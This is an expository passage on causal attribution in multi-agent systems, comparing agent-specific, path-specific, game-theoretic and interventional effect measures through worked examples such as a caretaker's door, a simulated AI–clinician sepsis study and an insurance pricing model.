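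| Effect agents | Path-specific effect, others frozen | Agent-specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0 | −1 |
| Relay | 0 | 0 |
| Operator and relay | −1 | −1 |

The agent-specific effect of the manager's action through the relay is zero because this effect counts only what an agent's changed behaviour does to the environment while the other agents behave as recorded. A relay that affects nothing except the next agent's behaviour always gets zero, and so would every link in a longer chain except the last. The order would not have reached the operator without the relay, but this is an effect of the relay's own decision to pass it on. If the analyst changes that decision, the total effect is −1, and all of it comes through the operator.

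Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in the grid game. When they made an actor pick up the green object, the planner responded with a new instruction, but its share of the effect was zero because an instruction moves nothing on the grid. The other actor's share was also zero, because it did not change its behaviour. In a second version, they changed the planner's instruction and let the actor follow it. All of the total effect then came through that actor's responses. In one sampled run, the team's reward rose from 183.2 to 209.0.

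### The guard who never moves

The agent-specific effect through an agent that doesn't react is always zero. For example, suppose a guard inside the caretaker's building sits in a chair all night whatever happens. The path-specific effect of closing the door through the guard is calculated by holding the visitor's behavior fixed and letting the guard respond. The visitor tries the closed door and damages the lock, the guard stays in the chair, and the loss is 1. The path-specific effect through the guard is therefore 1 − 10 = −9, even though the guard doesn't react.

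In the mixed run, the door is open, the visitor goes in and the guard sits in a chair. This is what happened on the recorded night, so the agent-specific effect is 0. An agent-specific effect is always 0 when the agent's later actions would have been the same under a and a*, because every action in the mixed run then matches the record, and the equations with the same noise give the recorded outcome.

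The −9 is the frozen effect from the first view and does not depend on the guard, so the analyst could get the same number by naming an object that takes no actions as the effect agent.

### The sepsis simulations

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the two measures in an adapted version of an existing simulator of sepsis treatment. The simulator describes a patient by heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and glucose. One in five patients has diabetes, which affects how glucose varies. The eight treatments are the possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. In each round the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts or replaces it. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital sooner.

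Both the clinicians and the patients were simulated. An algorithm computed a treatment policy for each of the two agents. It used the simulator's true probabilities for the clinician and an altered version for the AI, in which antibiotics worked better and vasopressors worse. The AI therefore recommended more antibiotics and fewer vasopressors than the clinician would have, so the two could disagree. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the two policies led to bad outcomes about equally often. Patients treated under the clinician's policy tended to go home earlier, while the AI's policy tended to keep them alive without curing them.

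The clinician is less likely to override the AI when the trust parameter is higher, and never does so at full trust. The parameter is the same in every state.

For each level of trust, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 runs in which the treatment failed. They estimated the total counterfactual effect of every alternative action that either agent, the AI or the clinician, could have taken, and kept the actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. This left 9,197 actions across all levels of trust. For each one, they computed the effect through the other agent, using both the agent-specific and the path-specific measure.

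Much of the effect of changing a recommendation could have come through the clinician. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the treatment would probably have succeeded if the AI had made its original recommendations and the clinician had behaved as though the AI had recommended something else. The recommended treatment itself may also have contributed a lot, because the effects through the clinician and through the patient's condition can both be large, as with the −8 and −9 for closing the door.

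The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 at full trust, because a clinician who never overrides the AI behaves the same way in the alternative run as in the record, like the guard. The path-specific effect through the clinician fell less clearly and was still positive at full trust, because it includes the patient's reaction to the new recommendation. The effect of the clinician's actions through the AI rose with trust. At zero trust, the path-specific measure again gave a counterintuitive positive value. In their follow-up, Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 failed runs and 8,728 actions, dividing the combined effect between the two agents, and found the same trends.

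This is good evidence that the agent-specific effect behaves sensibly where the right answer is known in advance. Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest that it could show, from recorded cases, how much a clinician trusts an AI. That is less convincing, because the alternative run requires the clinician's policy, which already includes the probability of overriding. An analyst who has that probability already knows the level of trust, and otherwise could estimate it more directly by counting overrides. The simulator supplied transition probabilities but no structural equations, so the analysis depends on an assumed form for them. The trends held under five other randomly chosen versions of that assumption.

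All 9,197 actions come from failed treatments and have a large total effect, so the 40% figure may not hold for the much larger number of recommendations that would have changed little. Real clinicians also don't override at a constant rate. They are presumably more likely to override a recommendation that looks wrong, which could make the effect through them larger or smaller than in the simulations.

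### Influence on behaviour alone

Researchers who train groups of agents were measuring influence before agent-specific effects were introduced. In an early example, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for changing what others do. They compare the probabilities of another agent's next action given what the first agent did with the same probabilities averaged over everything the first agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero if they are the same.

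In the door case, suppose the caretaker leaves the door open on half of all nights. The less predictable visitor goes through an open door 70% of the time and tries to go in 40% of the time overall. The influence of leaving the door open is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) ≈ 0.18

This calculation does not use the owner's losses. If the building were empty and the loss were 2 whether or not the visitor went in, the influence would still be 0.18, but the agent-specific effect would be 0. The influence is also the same on every night with an open door, while the agent-specific effect is −6.86 on the nights when this visitor goes in and 0 on the others.

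In the chain of command, the relay's behaviour depends entirely on the manager's. If the manager gives the order on half of all days, the influence of the order on the relay is ln 2, about 0.69, but the agent-specific effect through the relay is 0. The influence measure shows whether the relay responds to the manager, but it does not explain how the order led to the loss.

Ignoring the outcome is useful in training, because an agent can then learn to coordinate without seeing the others' rewards. Jaques and colleagues tried the method in two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Agents with the influence reward earned significantly higher total rewards as a group than ordinary agents did. One of them learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there were apples the neighbour couldn't see.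 Jaques and colleagues point out that an agent might also influence others in ways that don't help the group, since the measure doesn't distinguish helpful influence from unhelpful influence.

Later measures cover effects further in the future. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces one agent's action and uses a learned model to compare the teammates' predicted future states with and without the replacement. This comparison doesn't separate the teammates' responses from the environment's own reaction to the changed action. For teams of language models, *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines the effect of one agent's output on the team's final answer, given who can send messages to whom. This measure includes an outcome, but it is closer to a total effect because it doesn't isolate the part that came through any particular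 agent.

### Acting on someone else's chart

The agent-specific effect avoids the case where the visitor tries to go through a closed door, but its mixed run is also odd. The visitor walks on past an open door, even though their rule is to go through open doors. The effect depends on the table's loss of 2 for this case, and no record of this visitor will ever contain such a case.

For a single decision, this can be understood through Pearl's idea of bluffing, in which someone has persuaded the visitor that the door is closed. Extending the bluff over many steps makes it elaborate. On the ward, the clinician would have to see a false chart every day, showing the patient as they would have been after receiving E and the suggestions the AI would then have made. The clinician would treat the real patient, who had received C, according to the false chart.

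If the two patients stay alike, this does little harm to the comparison. If their conditions diverge, the clinician may take the real patient off a ventilator because the patient on the chart has recovered. The real patient then does badly in the mixed run, and the effect through the clinician comes out small, even if the clinician would have made a great difference to a patient who had received E.

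## Third view: let the other agents change their policies

Suppose the caretaker starts closing the door every evening. For a few nights the visitor finds it closed and walks on, but then starts bringing tools and forcing it open. The floors stay dry, and forcing the door leaves less time for stealing, so the owner now loses 6 a night instead of 10. On this view the effect of closing the door is 6 − 10 = −4.

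The earlier calculations also let the visitor respond, in a weaker sense. People can mean three things by it:

| Meaning of "respond" | What the visitor does at the closed door | Loss | Effect of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded action stays | Tries to go in, damages the lock | 1 | −9 |
| The action changes, the policy stays | Walks on | 0 | −10 |
| The visitor chooses a new policy | Forces the door with tools | 6 | −4 |

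A visitor who walks on from a closed door hasn't changed policy, because the old rule already covered closed doors. Bringing tools would be a new rule. The agent-specific effect doesn't cover that change, because it combines recorded actions with actions under the old rules. The structural causal model that Triantafyllou and colleagues use includes one fixed policy for each agent, so a new policy would require a new model.

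Other methods are similar, even when their descriptions suggest more. In *MACIE* the other agents "adapt", but only through a fixed causal model. *MAGIC* keeps the teammates' actions at the moment of the changed action and uses its learned model to predict the rest.

### A change that lasts

The strongest argument for the third view is that other agents notice changes that last or become known, and plan around them. An effect computed from their old policies therefore holds only until they notice the change.

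The insurer is deciding whether to pay for a self-closing door. For the less predictable visitor, who goes through an open door 70% of the time, the average effect was −7.5, provided the visitor never learns about the new door. If the visitor learns about it, still wants to get in on 70% of nights and now brings tools, the average loss is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The effect is then 4.2 − 7.6 = −3.4, less than half the reduction the insurer was counting on.

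UK home insurers were charging new customers low prices and then raising the price at renewal, so the Financial Conduct Authority proposed to ban different prices for the two groups. It expected renewing customers to pay less and customers overall to be better off. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) models this proposal with two firms and one customer, taking most of its figures from market data. Supplying a policy costs a firm £206, switching costs the customer £38, and 28% of customers never switch.

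Before the ban, both firms in the model charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244, the most they can charge without losing customers willing to switch. After the ban, the larger firm charges everyone £288 and the smaller one £250. Both earn more by charging their loyal customers more than by competing for new ones, and the average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and the average customer gains £20.

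An analysis that kept the firms' old pricing rules could not have given either result, because the ban forbids those rules. The model is highly simplified, as Hammond and colleagues say, so it is poor evidence about the real insurance market, but it does show that re-planning can reverse the sign of an effect.

### Decision rules as part of the graph

Hammond and colleagues treat the choice of a policy as part of the causal model. They start from a graph whose variables are chance events, decisions and the agents' payoffs. The decisions have no equations until the agents choose their policies. They call the model a structural causal game when all the other variables have structural equations.

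Each variable then gets an extra node that determines how it behaves. For a decision, the node holds the agent's decision rule. For any other variable, it holds the variable's probabilities given its direct causes. Arrows can run from other extra nodes into a decision-rule node, since an agent may choose its rule based on how the world works and what rules the others follow.

In the door case, an arrow runs from the caretaker's rule to the visitor's rule. Suppose carrying tools is worth the trouble only if the door is usually closed. The visitor's best rule is then to come empty-handed if the caretaker tends to leave the door open, and to bring tools otherwise. Ordinary causal models rule out such arrows because they assume that an analyst can change one variable's mechanism without changing the others.

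The model must also specify how agents choose. For each decision, a "rationality relation" lists the rules the agent might pick, given everything the choice depends on. The usual relation is best response, which allows any rule that maximizes expected payoff. It can list several rules because an agent may be indifferent between them. Hammond and colleagues' framework can also describe agents who accept a payoff close to the best.

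A set of rules is a "rational outcome" if each rule is on its agent's list given all the others. When every agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own rule.

The analyst can now intervene at two points:

- In a post-policy intervention, the agents have already chosen their policies when the change comes. The analyst solves the original game and then makes the change.
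- In a pre-policy intervention, the agents know about the change when they choose. The analyst makes the change and then solves the new game.

The difference lies in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in who moves first. If the caretaker closes the door one evening after the visitor has chosen a rule, the effect is −10. If the caretaker's rule becomes "always close it" and the visitor knows this when choosing a rule, the effect is −4. The difference of 6 is the effect through the arrow from the caretaker's rule to the visitor's. An analyst could switch this arrow off, as with any other path-specific effect, to recover the −10.

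### The same question asked before and after

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the two interventions with a worker who wants a job and can go to university first. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if hard-working and by 2 if lazy. The only input to the firm's hiring system is whether the applicant has a degree. The system's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard-working applicant, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for rejecting a hard-working one.

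This game has several kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees, so the worker's expected payoff is 5. In another, everybody goes because the firm hires graduates and tends to reject the rest, and the expected payoff is 3.5. In a third, half of the hard-working people go and none of the lazy ones do, and the expected payoff is 4.

Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know. This is a post-policy intervention, so the firm keeps its hiring rule. If the firm hires graduates, the worker's expected payoff is 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, or 3.5. But in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate, so any rule for treating graduates is consistent with that equilibrium. If the firm would reject them, the worker's expected payoff is −1.5. Hammond and colleagues give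 −1.5 and 3.5 as the answers. If the firm hired graduates some of the time, the expected payoff would be between the two.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows about it. A degree then gives the firm no information about the worker, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. Letting the firm re-plan has removed the ambiguity, leaving only this answer. If a change leads to a situation that an agent never had to consider, its old policy can be a poor guide to what it would do.

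### Several equilibria, or none

More often, re-planning makes the effect ambiguous. Suppose forcing the door takes two people, the visitor and a partner, and each brings tools only if the other is expected to. Once the door is always closed, there are two equilibria. In one, both bring tools and the owner loses 6. In the other, neither does and the owner loses 0. The effect of closing the door is −4 in the first equilibrium and −10 in the second.

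Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as a set of values, one for each rational outcome, so here it is {−10, −4}. They describe several ways to get a more usable answer from such a set.

An analyst can make a claim about all the equilibria, such as "closing the door always lowers the loss by at least 4". That may be enough for a caretaker deciding whether to close it. An analyst who needs one number can put probabilities on the equilibria, and equal weights give −7. In the insurance model, with equal weights, the ban lowers the share of customers who switch from 36% to 21.6%. But the share could have been 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% before the ban, and 0% or 43.2% after it. The drop of 14.4 percentage points therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Hammond and colleagues chose for illustration. The customers' average loss of £29 doesn't depend on the weights, because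 it is the same in every equilibrium.

A third option is to rule out implausible equilibria. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, one warehouse robot fetches orders quickly or slowly, and may break things if it hurries. A second robot sees which it does and decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages but may get in the first robot's way. Suppose the records show that the first robot hurried and the second patrolled. This behaviour fits at least two equilibria, which imply different expected payoffs for the first robot if it had gone slowly. In one, the second robot patrols whatever the first does, and the first robot's expected payoff would have fallen from 2 to 1. In another, the second robot patrols only if the first hurries, and the payoff would have stayed at 2.

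Game theorists would reject the equilibrium with constant patrols. Patrolling after a slow delivery lowers the second robot's reward by 1 and brings it no benefit, so its threat to patrol is empty. Requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out such threats, leaves only the second answer. This doesn't help with the two thieves, because neither of their equilibria depends on an empty threat. In both, each thief would be worse off changing plans alone.

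*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) defines a game to include an equilibrium concept and a rule for selecting among equilibria, and it treats an intervention as well defined if the changed system has a unique solution. This makes the choice of equilibrium explicit, but the analyst still has to justify the rule. Hammond and colleagues also point to "settable systems", an older framework in which the modeller specifies how the agents arrive at one equilibrium, which requires knowing much more about them.

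A game may also have no equilibrium of the required kind, which leaves the effect undefined. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a player makes two choices, forgets the first before making the second, and pays a penalty if they differ. An opponent profits from predicting the pair. If the player always makes the same pair of choices, the opponent exploits it, and if the player randomises each choice separately, the two often differ, so no pair of policies is stable. An equilibrium exists if the player can toss one coin beforehand and follow it both times. One also exists in any finite game where the agents never forget what they knew and did, such as the one with the caretaker and the visitor. Analysts of recorded cases probably encounter games with too many equilibria more often than games with none.

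### Taking the record into the new game

The ban and lottery examples are about what would happen in general. To ask about a particular night, the analyst also has to carry over what can be inferred from the record about that night's chance events, which is harder when the agents' policies change.

The answer again depends on which equation the analyst chooses, this time for the randomness in an agent's own choices. Hammond and colleagues suggest treating each agent as making a separate random draw for every policy it might follow and every situation it might face. Under this assumption, the less predictable visitor's decision to go through the open door is no evidence of what that visitor would have done at a closed one. The expected loss with the door closed is then 0.1, and the total effect is −9.9, between the −9.86 and −10 from the two equations in earlier sections. If a visitor adopts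 a new policy, the record still shows that it rained, but it gives no information about the random draws behind that policy.

The other difficulty is deciding which policies to carry over. Suppose the building's guard is indifferent between doing the rounds at nine and at ten, and the record shows nine. Hammond and colleagues describe two principles. Under the "simplicity principle", the analyst solves the whole game again after the change, so the guard might go at ten. Under the "closest possible world principle", the analyst keeps every rule that the change gives no reason to revise, so the guard still goes at nine while the visitor re-plans.

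Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle for most of their paper and give an algorithm for the closest-world principle in an appendix. The closest-world principle seems clearly better for explaining a recorded harm, because otherwise the "effect" of closing the door could include a change in the guard's rounds that closing the door did not cause.

Few people have tried any of this on real cases. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), which brings together causal and game-theoretic models, leaves out counterfactuals in games because "their practical utility is under scrutiny".

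### Which systems would re-plan?

The third view only matters for agents that would change their policies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses this property to define agents, roughly as systems that would change their policies if their actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

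Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. If this happens in one trial without warning, the mouse still goes right and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 30%. If it happens in every trial, the mouse learns to go left and its chance returns to 70%. Kenton and colleagues call a change to one trial, after learning has settled, a post-policy intervention, and a change to all trials a pre-policy intervention. An experimenter can therefore test whether a system would re-plan by making a lasting change to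 the consequences of its actions and checking whether its rule changes.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent on its own. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a policy that has been trained and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

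Suppose the visitor is a delivery robot with a frozen policy that goes through open doors and knocks things over. The effect of always closing the door remains −10 until someone retrains the robot. If the operator retrains it every month on recent deliveries, the old policy lasts a month at most, and the effect may change after that. An analyst who looks only at the robot's fixed behaviour would miss this possible change.

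Kenton and colleagues also give algorithms that use experiments to identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at. The experimenter must be able to intervene on how each variable behaves, which is realistic in a simulation but rarely elsewhere. Tom Everitt, a co-author of both this paper and the one on causality in games, doesn't see this as a serious weakness. In a comment on a forum post by zac_kenton, he wrote that the work's main value is "conceptual clarification" and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

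### One night or every night

The obvious reply to the third view is that the caretaker left the door open on one particular night, and nobody had announced a new habit of closing it. If the caretaker had closed it that evening, the visitor would have arrived without tools, seen a closed door and walked on, and the owner would have lost nothing. The visitor would not have brought tools in response to a decision made an hour earlier that they had no way of knowing about.

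This reply seems right for a single past decision that the others learned of only when it took effect, because their old policies are then facts of the case, like the rain. An old policy also covers more than it may seem to. If the visitor always keeps a crowbar in the car for closed doors, then using it is part of the old policy, and an analyst who left it out described the policy wrongly.

The line between the two kinds of response also depends on how long a period the analyst considers. A visitor might start bringing tools after finding the door closed three nights in a row. If the analyst includes earlier nights in the state, this is a single, unchanging rule, and the ordinary three-step calculation applies. If the caretaker closes the door for 30 nights that are otherwise like the recorded one, the effect under this rule is −10 on each of the first three nights and −4 on each of the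 other 27, or −138 in total. The total would be −300 under the visitor's old one-night rule and −120 if the visitor adapted from the start.

Written this way, the third view becomes a longer version of the total effect. The analyst no longer has to choose an equilibrium, because the learning rule determines where the visitor ends up, but now has to know how the visitor learns. Assuming an equilibrium removes that requirement, but it skips the first three nights and sometimes gives several answers.

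The case is harder when the recorded policies already reflect the habit behind the action. For example, the visitor may have come past that night because the caretaker was known to be careless. "If the caretaker had closed the door" could then mean that the caretaker was careful on that one evening, for which the effect is −10, or that the caretaker had a different reputation. With a different reputation, the visitor might have brought tools or gone to another building, and we can't tell which from the record of one night.

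## Fourth view: keep only effects that an experiment could test

The −8 for the effect through the visitor comes from an imagined night when the door is open but the visitor behaves as though it were closed. Nobody can create such a night just by opening or closing the door. Proponents of the fourth view exclude such quantities and keep only effects that an experiment could test, even an expensive one. They offer two replacements for the natural indirect effect, and each changes the question somewhat.

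### An assumption nobody can check

The statistician Philip Dawid objects to counterfactuals in general. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, so conclusions may depend on assumptions that nobody can test. He considers such reasoning unnecessary for estimating the likely effects of a treatment. By that standard, the −9.86 for the night of the theft is no better than the −8, and only averages such as the −7.5 are acceptable. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) recasts causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which people use outside data to help them choose what to do. This suits the insurer, but an owner asking about last night's theft has no such decision to make.

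A narrower objection accepts counterfactuals about one change at a time and rejects those that mix two. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, locate the problem in an independence assumption. As before, write Z for the visitor's action, a* for leaving the door open and a for closing it. To estimate the average natural indirect effect from data, Pearl's approach assumes:

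Y(a*, z) is independent of Z(a), for every z

In words, the loss that would follow if the door were open and the visitor did z is unrelated to what the visitor would do if the door were closed. Statisticians call this cross-world independence. On any one night the door is either open or closed, so an experimenter can learn Y(a*, z) or Z(a) but not both. Robins and Richardson point out that to check the independence directly, an experimenter would have to close the door, note what the visitor does, and then "return each subject to their pre-intervention state" before opening it. This is rarely possible with people, and never possible when the outcome is death.

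Modellers can assume cross-world independence without noticing. It follows from independent noise terms in a structural causal model, which Triantafyllou and colleagues assume, in the simple case with one mediator and no other variables. Andrews and Didelez (2020) warn in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that researchers therefore tend to check only for ordinary confounding, which is not enough.

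To see why, suppose the outcome is whether the visitor steals the building's valuables, which are on the desk on half of all nights and in a safe on the others. The less predictable visitor wanders through an open door on 70% of nights, whether or not the valuables are out, and takes them if they are. But the visitor tries a closed door only when tipped off that the valuables are out, which happens on 10% of nights. An experimenter who records whether the door is open, what the visitor does and whether a theft occurs finds that a visitor who goes through the open door steals something half the time. Sending the visitor in on random nights gives the same result. Neither finding is evidence of a hidden common cause.

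If the door were open and the visitor acted as though it were closed, the visitor would go in on 10% of nights, always when the valuables are out. The theft rate would be 10%, compared with 35% when the visitor sees an open door, so the average effect through the visitor is −25 percentage points. An analyst who assumes cross-world independence would multiply 10% by one half, get a theft rate of 5%, and report an effect of −30 points. No experiment on the door and the visitor can decide between the two answers. Such experiments can only narrow the effect to between −35 and −25 points, by the same reasoning as the bounds that Andrews and Didelez give for binary variables.

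Andrews and Didelez construct a medical example with this structure. Knee replacement may improve older people's quality of life partly by letting them walk faster. They imagine a gene that slows walking by damaging the natural knee and also causes bad scarring after surgery. In people who have the operation, the gene affects quality of life through the scars but not through walking speed, because the joint is artificial. In people who don't, it slows walking but causes no surgical scars. The gene therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group, but it links a person's quality of life after surgery to the walking speed that person would have had without surgery. Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, although studies have found a genetic component in both walking speed and scarring.

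In its strict form, the objection is that a theory isn't scientific if it makes some predictions that no experiment could refute. Robins and Richardson describe this view but don't fully share it. They note that some experiments that could refute a causal claim are infeasible or unethical, and that even a feasible one relies on untested assumptions, such as that its subjects resemble everyone else. In a comment on Dawid's article, Pearl (2000) argues that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical meaning as scientific laws do.

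These replies seem stronger for the total effect than for the effect through the visitor. Nobody can rerun a particular night, but an experimenter can check the average total effect by closing the door on random nights. In the example with the tip, the results of every possible experiment on the door and the visitor would match the analyst's model, yet the analyst's −30 is still wrong.

### Splitting the action into parts

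The first replacement divides the action into components that someone could change separately. An open door does two things. It lets in rain and people, and it shows a passer-by that the building is open. A screen painted to look like a closed door could hide the opening from the visitor while the rain still got in. A closed door made of very clear glass would do the reverse. With the less predictable visitor and the original losses, the average losses would be:

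| | Looks open | Looks closed |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway open | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Doorway closed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary nights supply the top left and bottom right cells. The other two need the screen or the glass. Separable effects compare these cells with the ordinary open door:

separable indirect effect = E[Y, doorway open, looks closed] − E[Y, doorway open, looks open]

separable direct effect = E[Y, doorway closed, looks open] − E[Y, doorway open, looks open]

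They are 2.8 − 7.6 = −4.8 and 0.7 − 7.6 = −6.9, the same as the average natural effects. But neither formula refers to what the visitor would have done on some other night. An experimenter can put the screen up on random nights and compare the losses.

Robins and Richardson developed this idea from an example of Pearl's. In the example, a manufacturer finds a way to remove nicotine from tobacco, and researchers want to predict the rate of heart attacks among smokers who switch. They have data, including each person's blood pressure, from a trial in which some smokers quit. Pearl presented the rate as a natural-effect quantity, the rate if people smoked but had the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Robins and Richardson noticed that his example describes changing the cigarette and never mentions an intervention on blood pressure. They therefore replaced smoking with two variables,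 nicotine and everything else in the smoke.

In the trial data, people either have both components or neither, so nobody has smoked a nicotine-free cigarette. The researchers can still predict the result if nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure and the rest of the smoke doesn't affect blood pressure:

predicted rate = sum over z of P(heart attack given smoker, blood pressure z) × P(blood pressure z given non-smoker)

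Pearl's approach gives the same formula, but he justifies it by assuming cross-world independence. In the two-component version, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes can show that the prediction is wrong. An experiment can do the same in the valuables example. From the ordinary nights, an analyst would predict thefts on 5% of nights with the screen up, but an experiment would show thefts on 10% and reveal the tip.

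The new assumptions about the components are that the screen keeps out no rain and that the visitor treats it as an ordinary closed door. These are much easier to discuss than cross-world independence. Robins, Richardson and Pearl (2010) disagreed on Pearl's blog about how far causal claims depend on manipulation. Robins and Richardson argued that tying a claim to a manipulation makes clear which counterfactual world the speaker has in mind. In their paper, they add that the search for a suitable manipulation sometimes shows that the manipulation would be "quite a stretch".

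The split is easy in some multi-agent cases. A hospital system could show the clinician a suggestion of treatment E while the standing order, which applies if the clinician does nothing, remains C. With software agents, an engineer can edit the message that one of them receives. The split is harder when the case runs over several days. One part of Monday's treatment would have to change only what the clinician sees on Tuesday, and another only the patient's health, but the clinician sees the patient's health, so the second part would change both.

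Researchers can decide which component carries the patient's condition, or give it a component of its own, but either choice changes the effect being measured. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) reviews these options and concludes that separable effects can no longer be interpreted as mediation when such a variable is present. Such variables are usual in a multi-agent Markov decision process, because almost every intermediate state affects both what the agents do next and the states that follow.

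### Drawing the response at random

The second replacement doesn't need a screen. The experimenter first closes the door on many nights and notes how often the visitor tries to go in. Then, with the door open, the experimenter sends the visitor in or keeps them out at random, at the noted rate. Write G(a) for a random draw from the distribution that the visitor's action has under a. If the record includes facts that were settled before the action, such as the day of the week, the draw comes from nights that share them. The randomised interventional indirect effect is:

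interventional indirect effect = E[Y(a*, G(a))] − E[Y(a*, G(a*))]

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) holds the action at the alternative. The formula here holds it at the action taken, to match Pearl's natural indirect effect. It differs from that effect only in replacing Z(a) with G(a), so a case gets a typical response to action a instead of its own. An experimenter could carry out the intervention in each half of the formula on a single night, and cross-world independence is not needed.

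For the less predictable visitor, this again gives 2.8 − 7.6 = −4.8. In the example with the tip, the experimenter's random draws send the visitor in on 10% of nights, regardless of what is on the desk. The theft rate is then 5%, compared with 35% when the draws follow the open-door rate, so the effect is −30 percentage points. That is the right answer to this question, although the natural effect is −25 points.

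Neither figure is for a particular night. To get one for the night of the theft, an analyst could subtract the recorded loss of 10 from the expected loss of 2.8, which gives −7.2. On a night when the visitor walked past the open door, the same calculation gives 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, as though a closed door would have made this visitor more likely to go in. The random draw doesn't use the information about the visitor in that night's record.

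Random draws also work when the action affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome, such as the patient's condition on Tuesday. In that case, the average natural effect can't be computed from data, but the interventional effect can if the variable is recorded. This largely explains why the method became popular.

### An effect through nobody

Miles proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero if no individual's outcome changes through the mediator. He calls this minimal requirement the sharp null criterion. Natural indirect effects meet it, but randomised interventional effects don't.

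A variant of the door case has the same structure as his counterexample. A guard sleeps in the hall, and the lock is now too strong for the visitor to damage. On half of all nights the guard sleeps lightly. If the door is open on one of those nights, the draught wakes the guard, who turns on the light and locks the valuables away. The visitor sees the light and walks on. On the other nights the guard sleeps through anything. The visitor tries to go in whenever the light is off.

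| | Light sleeper (half of nights) | Heavy sleeper (half of nights) |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | Visitor walks on, loss 2 | Visitor goes in, loss 10 |
| Door closed | Visitor tries the door, loss 0 | Visitor tries the door, loss 0 |

When the guard is a light sleeper, closing the door changes what the visitor does, but the visitor's action doesn't affect the loss, because the valuables are locked away or the lock holds. When the guard is a heavy sleeper, the visitor's action affects the loss if the door is open, but the visitor does the same thing whether the door is open or closed. So closing the door never changes the loss through the visitor.

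The visitor tries to go in every night when the door is closed and on half of the nights when it is open. If the door is open but the experimenter uses the closed-door rate, the visitor always goes in, and the average loss is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. At the open-door rate, the visitor goes in on half of the heavy sleeper's nights, and the average loss is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. The interventional indirect effect of closing the door is +2. The random draws change the visitor's behaviour on the heavy sleeper's nights, although closing the door actually changes it only on the light sleeper's nights.

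They also change the total effect. The average loss with an open door is 6, because the visitor goes in exactly when the valuables are out. Random draws at the same open-door rate remove that connection and give an average loss of 4. Interventional direct and indirect effects therefore add up to a modified total effect of −4 here, not the actual −6.

In Miles's own example, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the effect, with nobody affected through the mediator, is:

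π(1 − π)(2β − 1)

Here π is the share of people whose mediator responds to the treatment but doesn't affect their outcome, and β is the probability that the mediator equals 1 under treatment. With π at one half, the effect approaches 1/4 as β approaches 1, and −1/4 as β approaches 0. Miles also tries two versions in which the random draw depends on the intermediate variable, which corresponds to the guard in the door case. One still fails the criterion, and the other equals the natural indirect effect, which the data can't determine.

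VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who defend the method, anticipated this problem in a 2017 passage that Miles quotes. They say that such a result would occur only in "extremely unusual settings", where the people whose mediator responds to the treatment are completely different from those whose mediator affects the outcome. This is a reasonable point about the zero case. Miles replies that an analyst who relies on it is adding an assumption, and that the effect can have the wrong sign even when the two groups partly overlap. For example, suppose in the door case that the guard is off duty on a tenth of nights, that on those nights the visitor goes in only if the door is open, and that light and heavy sleepers share the remaining nights equally. Closing the door lowers the loss through the visitor by 8 on a tenth of nights and has no effect through the visitor on the rest, but the interventional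 effect is 0.55 × (0.9 − 0.55) × 8, or about +1.5.

That kind of separation may be rare among patients, but it seems more likely among agents with different roles, where one agent's reaction can determine both what a second agent does and whether that action affects the outcome.

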